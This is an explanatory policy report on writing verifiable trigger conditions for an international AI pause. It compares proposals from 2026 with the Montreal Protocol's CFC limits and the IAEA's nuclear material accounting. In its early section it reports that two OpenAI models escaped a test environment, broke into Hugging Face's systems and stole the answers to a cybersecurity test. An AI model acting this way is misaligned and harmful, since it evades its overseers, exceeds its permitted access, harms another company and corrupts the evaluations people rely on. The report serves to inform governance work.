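# Writing verifiable trigger conditions for an international pause on AI development

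## What a trigger condition is, and why an AI pause might need one

A trigger condition, or trigger, is the part of an agreement that requires a promised action once the parties have established, by a procedure agreed in advance, that some observable state of affairs exists. In AI policy, the action under discussion is usually a pause, a temporary stop to training more capable models. During 2026, the heads of AI companies, many of their employees and the UN Secretary-General all called for some way to slow AI development. Much of the disagreement among them and their critics is about what would have to happen before a slowdown began.

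Two governments that promise to "pause if AI becomes dangerous" have agreed on very little. They have not settled how to measure danger, what level of danger would trigger a pause, or who would decide. They have also left open what a pause would stop, how long it would last, and what would happen while they argued.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has promised in its safety policy to pause development at the highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold,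 and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Without a public ruling on the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the pledge had taken effect or the company had simply used its own judgement.

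### The six parts of a trigger

A complete trigger settles six matters. The example in the right-hand column is invented, and its numbers are arbitrary.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What the parties watch | The share of an AI company's research tasks that AI completes without human help |
| Threshold | The value at which the action falls due | Half of all tasks |
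| Measurement procedure | Who measures, how and how often | Outside assessors check a random sample of 500 tasks every three months |
| Body that makes the finding | Who formally declares the trigger met or unmet | A panel of nine scientists, by majority vote |
| Consequence | What must stop, where and for how long | All parties halt training runs above an agreed size for 90 days |
| Default outcome | What happens if there is no agreement on a finding | After 30 days without a ruling, the pause begins |

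The indicator is a proxy. Nobody can measure danger directly, so the parties track something they believe rises with it, and they can be wrong about that.

The default outcome determines who gains from delay. A party that wants to keep training has reason to prolong the argument if training continues until the panel rules, while its rival has reason to do so if training stops in the meantime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, allows training by default. A declared training run counts as approved if the supervising agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. The draft also lets the agency pause a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities, but it does not set a threshold for when capabilities count as worrisome.

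### What makes a trigger usable between rivals

A clause can contain all six parts and still fail, because the parties to an AI pause would be competitors. Three qualities matter most.

A trigger should be observable by a rival. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it has enough confidence that the other is also holding back. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and sets a lower standard, that cheating be detectable enough and its consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. A test score that a company keeps private doesn't meet even this standard, because a rival can't see it.

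A trigger condition should also be hard to dispute, because two governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, heat and power use may show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To address this problem, the agreement proposed by MIRI's researchers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

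Finally, a trigger should resist strategic ambiguity, which is vagueness that a party keeps on purpose to leave itself room to act. The text can be vague, as when it uses a word like "worrisome". A company can also create ambiguity through its conduct, by declining to say whether it has reached a threshold or by testing a new model so lightly that it never gets an alarming result. Better definitions do little about vague conduct. It helps more to treat a refusal to report as if the threshold had been crossed, because a company then can't avoid the trigger by staying silent.

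### False alarms and missed alarms

Every trigger based on a proxy for danger will sometimes be wrong. It may be declared met when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or unmet when the danger is present (a missed alarm). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Suppose harmless models score 40 on average on a test and dangerous ones score 60, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 would wrongly stop about 16% of the harmless models and let through about 16% of the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to 60 would cut false alarms to about 2% but let through half of the dangerous models. Lowering it to 40 would swap those two error rates. Only a better test would reduce both errors. If the standard deviation fell to 5, a threshold of 50 would produce each error about 2% of the time.

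The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed one. Pausing has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a missed alarm is 99 times as harmful as a false one should want to pause at a probability of 1%, while someone who thinks the two are equally harmful should wait for 50%.

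Much of the disagreement over AI pauses is about how the harm of pausing unnecessarily compares with the harm of failing to pause when needed. The AI researcher Katja Grace argues that the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little, and thinks there is little risk that a halted field would stay halted for an extremely long time (Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*). Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, give more weight to the harm of a false alarm. They write that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour, and that frightened politicians might adopt draconian measures (Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*). Two governments that disagree this much about the harms could accept the same test and the same result and still want different thresholds.

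### Where in a model's life a trigger can attach

Companies build a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, in stages. In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of data well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and draws out particular abilities, such as writing software or working through a long task. The company's own staff then use the model, often to help build the next one. Fist and Khan estimate that this in-house use goes on for weeks or months before the public gets the model.

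A trigger can attach to any stage: the planned size of a pretraining run, a test result after post-training, the amount of research the model does inside the company, or an accident after release. Later stages offer better evidence but leave less time to act on it. The incidents of summer 2026 are a strong reason not to wait for release. According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), they happened during research and testing, before any outside party had access to the models. (Nolan gives a slightly different account, in which one of the two OpenAI models had just been released and the other was an internal prototype.) Scher and colleagues would act even earlier, before training starts. They reason that once a dangerous model exists, running it is enough to cause harm, and governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new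 models.

How much a restriction delays AI progress also depends on the stage of development it applies to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled two of the measures taken up by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The first is a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that applying this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. The second, a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The comparison is uneven because the wait recurs with every new model and the delay does not, and both figures come from a speculative forecasting model. Still,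 it gives a reason to doubt that halting pretraining alone would achieve much.

### Halt now, agree when to brake, slow down, or carry on

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans large training runs now, potentially for decades, rather than wait for a trigger. They write that the field lacks reliable methods for predicting when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a policy of pausing later risks discovering the threshold only after crossing it. They also think delay would make a ban harder, because AI chips spread and governments may start building secret facilities. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not help a driver who cannot see the edge (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic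 is willing to pace the frontier*).

The argument depends on its claim about warning. The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted the intelligence services' practice of "indications and warning" to spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system, according to its *Ahead of Beijing*. How much notice such signs would give is an open question. In any case, a halt would need triggers for ending it. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and an established consensus that the methods work, and somebody would have to judge whether each had been met.

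Wagman's proposal of September 2026 is the clearest case for a conditional pause. One of her headings reads, "Do not negotiate how fast AI should move. Negotiate when to brake." She expects no agreement between Washington and Beijing on surveillance, censorship or military use. But neither government gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe, and she thinks this shared interest is enough to start from. The two governments would agree on early indicators. If these appeared, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached the dangerous capability. The indicators she suggests include rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing.

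This list of indicators is useful, but its thresholds are still adjectives ("rapid", "sharp", "unusual"), and the hard bargaining would be over the numbers that replace them. Fist and Khan see a chance for agreement with people who oppose slowing down because they doubt that AI will ever automate much of AI research. Those people would give up little by accepting a threshold they expect nobody to reach.

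Two objections bear on whether such a bargain would hold. First, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies promising to pause if their rivals do would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. He proposes instead that one company stop first and resume if nobody follows. Second, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines belong in US–China talks only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust, whereas Wagman designs her pact for governments that do not trust each other.

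"Pacing" is a middle course between a conditional pause and business as usual. The word spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026 signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies and endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up.

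The statement is also strategically ambiguous. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgent, while another wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could cover anything from today's security breaches to the replacement of humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints all these remarks, agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought it the right choice because it let people with different fears sign the same text (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). He is probably right about a petition, but the same wording in a trigger clause would postpone the disagreement until somebody has to stop a training run.

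Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe development was not possible. That is also a conditional pause, with the company's own belief as the indicator. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the claim that a pause is infeasible, arguing that on-site inspectors who can examine hardware and question staff could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This argument assumes that governments would let the inspectors in.

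In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They therefore think critics who treat slower capability growth as the main protection make the same mistake as the industry's enthusiasts. They would focus instead on reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Their position is still partly compatible with triggers, because they grant that slowing the pace of change can "buy valuable time" and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning.

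### The position in December 2026

No international agreement to pause AI development exists, with or without a trigger. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). On 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

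Governments can stop a model without any agreed trigger, and the US government already has. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of one of its own models after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes the administration as acting with "few rules or transparency".

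## The Montreal Protocol: limits on what is produced, revised on scientific advice

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty for phasing out chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. To protect the ozone layer, the negotiators limited how many tonnes of each chemical a country could make and trade. They wrote no obligation about the condition of the layer itself.

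A limit on ozone loss would have been very hard to enforce. Every country's emissions mix in the same atmosphere, so a thinning layer over Australia doesn't reveal which government broke its promise. The damage also comes late, because CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, stays in the air for more than 50 years on average. Tonnes produced and shipped are easier to check, because factories keep production records, customs officers see shipments, and each government answers for its own total. But limits on tonnes protect ozone only if the parties have the chemistry right and the reported figures are true.

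### How the treaty counts

The original wording appears in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988). "Production" there means the amount a country makes minus the amount it destroys by approved methods. "Consumption" has little to do with use in the ordinary sense:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Nobody has to find out who sprayed which aerosol can. Chemicals already inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator, don't count either.

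The protocol weights each term by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of a chemical destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8). Its production is 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 ODP tonnes. If it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and exports 300 tonnes of its CFC-11, its consumption is 1,400 + 200 − 300 = 1,300 ODP tonnes.

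The weighting lets a country choose where to cut, since giving up 400 tonnes of CFC-11 counts the same as giving up 500 tonnes of CFC-113. Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and had weights of up to 10, fell under a separate limit, so a country couldn't offset them with cuts in CFCs. The table lists one halon's weight as "to be determined", and a footnote calls all the weights estimates open to revision. The negotiators could sign before the science was finished because they had also agreed how to update the numbers.

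### The numerical conditions

Most of the limits are percentages of what a country made and consumed in 1986. The 1987 text required industrial countries to freeze CFCs at that level from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of it from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Governments signed in September 1987, after the baseline year had ended, so no country could get a larger allowance by raising its output. The text made an exception for some factories already under construction.

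The last of these cuts, of 50%, was the default. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, published by the treaty's administrative office, it would apply unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of their total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to avoid the cut had to win that vote, and delay did not help it. MIRI's draft AI treaty instead puts the burden on the supervising agency, letting a training run go ahead if the agency does not respond.

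The entry-into-force rule is the closest the treaty comes to a full trigger. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. The consumption test protected early joiners from binding themselves while the largest users stayed out. Enough governments ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on the planned date.

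A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 ODP kilograms per person a year could delay the control measures by ten years, provided it stayed within that limit. For a country of 50 million people, the limit would be 15,000 ODP tonnes a year. A country could qualify on the day the treaty took effect for it or at any time in the following ten years. The arithmetic is simple, but someone still had to rule on cases. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that a committee of the parties came to play a central part in deciding how to classify and reclassify countries.

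### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

Article 6 requires the parties to review the control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990. Before each review they appoint panels of experts in science, environment, technology and economics, who have a year to report. The parties may then vote for an "adjustment", which changes the limits or the ODP weights of chemicals already on the treaty's lists.

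The parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. Under the 1987 rule, if that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could adopt it if those parties accounted for at least half of all parties' total consumption. This gave the biggest users a lot of influence. The current version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* replaces the consumption test with two majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest, so either group can block a change. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out.

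The adjustment procedure is quick by treaty standards. The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An adjustment can be as small as a change to one number. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, a less damaging family of CFC substitutes. Together, the adjustments had a large effect. The 1987 text would have let industrial countries keep half their 1986 level of CFCs from 1998, while the adjusted text allowed 25% in 1994 and nothing from 1996, apart from agreed essential uses and some production for developing countries.

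The power does not extend to adding new chemicals. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, gives the example of Russia, which had not ratified the amendment agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. Russia was still bound by the adjustments from the same meeting, because they sped up the phase-out of chemicals it had already agreed to control.

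For an AI agreement, this is probably the most useful part of the treaty to copy. Any threshold written in 2026 will soon look dated, and governments could let a qualified majority change it without renegotiating the whole agreement. But no ozone reading automatically triggers action under the Protocol. Its scientists report, and governments then decide whether to act. That worked among parties that broadly wanted the same outcome, but two rivals who each suspect the other of wanting to slow them down would have more reason to agree in advance on what crossing a threshold would require. With only two parties, a two-thirds vote would also require both to agree.

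### Russia reports its own breach

The 1987 text did not say what would happen to a country that broke the limits. Victor recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks, which some Europeans saw as a tactic to clutter the agenda, and that the negotiators settled for a short article postponing the matter. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992.

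Under this procedure, a party can report another party's failure, with supporting evidence, or admit its own. The Secretariat can also raise a case, though Victor found it "highly reluctant" to do so. The Implementation Committee, with representatives of ten parties, examines the case and makes recommendations. Only the Meeting of the Parties, where every member government sits, can decide whether a party has failed to comply and choose the response. Its listed options range from technical and financial help, through a formal caution, to suspending a country's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights.

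The first serious test came in May 1995, when Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending its production and consumption of CFCs and several other chemicals. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined it in a statement about their own difficulties. The Committee treated the statement as a formal submission, and in December the parties ruled, over Russia's objections, on a breach that had not yet happened. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records that Russia was in compliance in 1995 and that the parties expected it not to be in 1996. The parties restricted Russia's exports and recommended international aid, with payment conditional on Russia settling any questions with the Committee.

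Harsher treatment would have hurt other countries too. An expert panel cited by Werksman found that Russia was the region's only producer and the main supplier to at least 20 countries. The parties therefore let it keep selling to certain former Soviet republics, provided nobody re-exported the goods.

Russia breached its limit as predicted, reporting consumption of 13,955 ODP tonnes for 1996, when its limit was zero, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* of 1998. The decision lists Russia's commitments, including CFC consumption of no more than 6,280 ODP tonnes in 1999 and an end to production by June 2000. The parties promised to treat Russia like a party in good standing while it kept to the plan, and warned that they would consider cutting off trade in the chemicals if it didn't. Donors agreed to pay for closing the factories, which the head of the UN Environment Programme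 said held half of the world's capacity for making CFCs and halons (edie, *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*).

This was a sensible way to treat a government that wanted to comply and couldn't afford to. The case is less informative about how the procedure would handle a government that hides a violation, because Russia itself supplied the evidence. Victor noted in 1996 that the Committee's work on data reporting had gone almost entirely into chasing missing figures, and very little into checking whether the figures it received were accurate. He also explains that the parties never gave it stronger powers because the limits were strict, and countries unsure of meeting them did not want a tough procedure. Governments could strike the same bargain over AI, accepting a low threshold only if crossing it has few consequences.

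### Undeclared CFC-11 shows up in the air

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. Countries appeared to be complying, because reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that this was almost certainly false. Their method begins with a simple balance. The amount of gas in the air changes each year by what people release minus what the atmosphere destroys, so

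emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

The researchers took 57.5 years as the average lifetime of CFC-11, so roughly one part in 57.5 breaks down each year. If the air held 5,750,000 tonnes, for example, about 100,000 tonnes would break down in a year. If the total then fell by only 33,000 tonnes, somebody must have released about 67,000.

Air samples from remote sites showed CFC-11 declining about 50% more slowly after 2012 than in the decade before. The researchers estimated from this that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Two other observations supported the estimate. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air with high levels of CFC-11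 also began to show high levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a correlation absent before 2012.

The other explanations did not fit well. Old foam and refrigerators still hold a large stock of CFC-11 (the "bank"), but the share of it leaking out would have had to double over 15 years. Accidental production in other chemical processes was probably small. Changes in atmospheric circulation explained part of the signal, and Montzka and colleagues warned that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. They still concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without declaring it.

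*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how wind carries gases. It could not locate the source of the rest because large regions have no monitoring station nearby. A 2022 study summarised by the Ozone Secretariat attributed about 86% of the rise to Asia as a whole and suggested that western and tropical Asia had also contributed.

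According to the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, the parties' technical experts later estimated that between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes of CFC-11 had been made from 2007 to 2019, most likely for insulating foam. For comparison, world production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The estimated range is wide because the treaty limits production while the instruments detect emissions, and foam releases its CFC-11 slowly over decades. If the 2007 starting date is right, the violation went on for about 11 years before anybody published strong evidence of it. Scientists had seen that atmospheric CFC-11 didn't start falling faster after 2002, as it should have, but they had no explanation for the discrepancy.

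The official reaction was cautious. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, adopted in 2018, the parties expressed "serious concern", commissioned reports and asked every government to disclose possible breaches, but named no country. In *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, presented what it called compelling evidence of illegal production and use in China. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 attribution but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties.

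Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the global sampling networks, estimated that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The Secretariat expects only a small delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

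In a statement from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test" that the treaty had apparently passed. That is a fair judgment of the outcome, but the treaty's own reporting system missed the violation entirely. Scientists found it using instruments outside the suspected country's control, and publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have done more to end it than the non-compliance procedure did. An AI agreement that relied on declarations by companies or governments would need some equivalent way to detect violations independently.

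### The feedstock exemption

The 1987 definition of production covered everything a country made and did not destroy. The parties later amended *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) to also subtract any amount "entirely used as feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals", on the reasoning that a chemical used up as raw material never reaches the ozone layer.

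A factory can lawfully make large amounts of a banned substance if its owner says it is feedstock for another product. Some of it may leak or be diverted to other buyers. A tonne made for feedstock looks the same as a tonne made for foam, so an inspector has to follow the chemical after it leaves the production line, a task the original formula avoided. After the CFC-11 discovery, the parties reminded one another to license trade in feedstocks. In a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, they also asked their experts to look for links with carbon tetrachloride, the usual raw material for CFC-11.

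EIA (2023) describes a much broader set of fluorinated gases whose measured emissions are unreported or unexplained. One is HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant and feedstock. The treaty's scientific panel found that 2023 emissions of HFC-23, inferred from atmospheric measurements, exceeded the reported figure by more than 11,000 tonnes.

An AI pause would face pressure for similar exemptions, most obviously for safety research. Whether an experiment makes models safer or more capable can depend on what the company does with the result, so an exemption based on purpose would be hard to police.

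### Why ozone was the easier case

CFCs had substitutes, so a refrigerator maker could change the coolant and go on selling refrigerators. The treaty also committed richer countries to helping poorer ones get the new technology. Even so, the Secretariat lists the price and availability of alternatives among the likely reasons CFCs were used illegally to make foam. A government asked to give up the most capable AI models has no replacement that offers the same economic and military advantage.

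The small number of producers also helped, because paying to close one country's factories could remove half of the world's production capacity. This advantage partly carries over to AI, because only a few companies build frontier models. But anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them at almost no cost, whereas every tonne of CFCs has to be manufactured.

The link between the quantity the protocol limited and the resulting harm was also stable. A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage now as it did in 1986, whereas a given amount of training compute, the nearest equivalent input for AI, produces more capable models as methods improve. Stations in other countries can detect CFC-11 emissions because the gas drifts across borders, but a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

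The Protocol's timetable would be too slow for AI in any case. Scientific reviews can be four years apart, and the London adjustments took effect more than eight months after the vote. Fist and Khan estimate that AI companies keep a new model in-house for less time than that, from weeks to months.

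## Nuclear safeguards: how much missing material counts, and who says so

The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on figures that governments report about themselves. Nuclear safeguards also use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who take their own measurements to check that material in civilian nuclear plants does not end up in weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections.

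Each of these countries signs an agreement that follows a standard model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. The objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material from peaceful use for weapons or for an unknown purpose. The model does not define "significant" in kilograms or "timely" in days. The agency chose those numbers separately, so revising them would not require a new treaty.

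### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a loss on how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The table combines figures from the 2001 and 2022 editions of the agency's glossary of safeguards terms.

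| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh HEU | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

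The conversion times assume that the country already has every factory it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time estimated for that material. A country this well prepared could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, while the agency aims to detect the loss within a month.

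The significant quantity also determines how much inspectors measure. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that a thief would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg. The agency's formula for the number of cans to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D the number a thief would have to empty, and β the accepted chance of missing the theft. For a 90% chance of catching it, β is 0.1 and inspectors need to check 176 of the 400 cans.

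*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities are about eight times too large, which would put the right figure for plutonium near 1 kg. The agency replies that its figures are approximate and allow for losses in processing. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg looks reasonable for a first, crude weapon but too high for a skilled designer. However, a lower threshold would require more checking. At 1 kg, emptying a single can would be enough to reach the threshold, so inspectors would have to check 360 of the 400 cans.

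### Balancing the books

Counting works when material comes in separate items, such as cans or fuel rods. If one is missing, something is wrong. It does not work in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. There, the operator treats the plant like a bank account and compares what should be present with what a stocktaking finds:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

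If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships out 7,960 kg and finds 110 kg at the end, then 30 kg is unaccounted for. This difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to equipment. It can also be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

INFCIRC/153 therefore asks the agency to report the missing amount together with the limits of accuracy. A plant operator who wanted to steal plutonium could exploit those limits without falsifying any records. He would remove the material, let the loss appear in the books, and hope that everyone attributed it to measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for".

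AI inspectors would need to do both kinds of accounting, because they could count chips one by one but would have to estimate how much computing the chips had done.

### Why a loss must reach 3.3 standard deviations

Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If nothing is missing, the balance averages zero. The agency wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, so it sets the alarm at 1.645σ, the point above which 5% of a bell curve lies.

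Now suppose that somebody takes an amount L. The curve keeps its shape but centres on L. For the balance to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, L has to be another 1.645σ above it:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Lyman (2005) states the same rule in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* as 3.29 × the relative measurement error × the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings. The agency expects an error of about 1% at a reprocessing plant, so σ is 80 kg for a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The alarm threshold is 132 kg, and a loss must reach 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of being detected. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg.

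If exactly 8 kg of plutonium were missing, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if none were missing. To catch such a loss reliably with an annual balance, the plant would need to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03%.

Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports have done since the September 2001 attacks. Allowing false alarms 20% of the time would help only a little, lowering the smallest loss the agency could reliably detect from 263 kg to about 199 kg. He also points out that the agency used to have a more modest official goal, based on what a plant's measurements could detect, and had dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspects that dropping the goal hid an embarrassing number, though some people saw it as a tightening of standards.

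### What monthly balances change

One remedy is to account for the material more often. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1% error is only 6.7 kg. The table ignores errors in measuring the stock inside the plant, which would make every figure somewhat worse.

| Balance | Standard deviation | Loss caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One annual balance | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One monthly balance, with the whole loss in that month | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
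| Twelve monthly balances added up, with unrelated errors | 23 kg | 76 kg |
| Twelve monthly balances added up, with the same error each time | 80 kg | 263 kg |

Monthly balances are much better at detecting rapid theft, though the detectable monthly loss of 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities. They also produce more false alarms. With twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 46% chance of at least one alarm even if no material has been diverted. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole year would raise the detectable monthly loss to nearly 29 kg.

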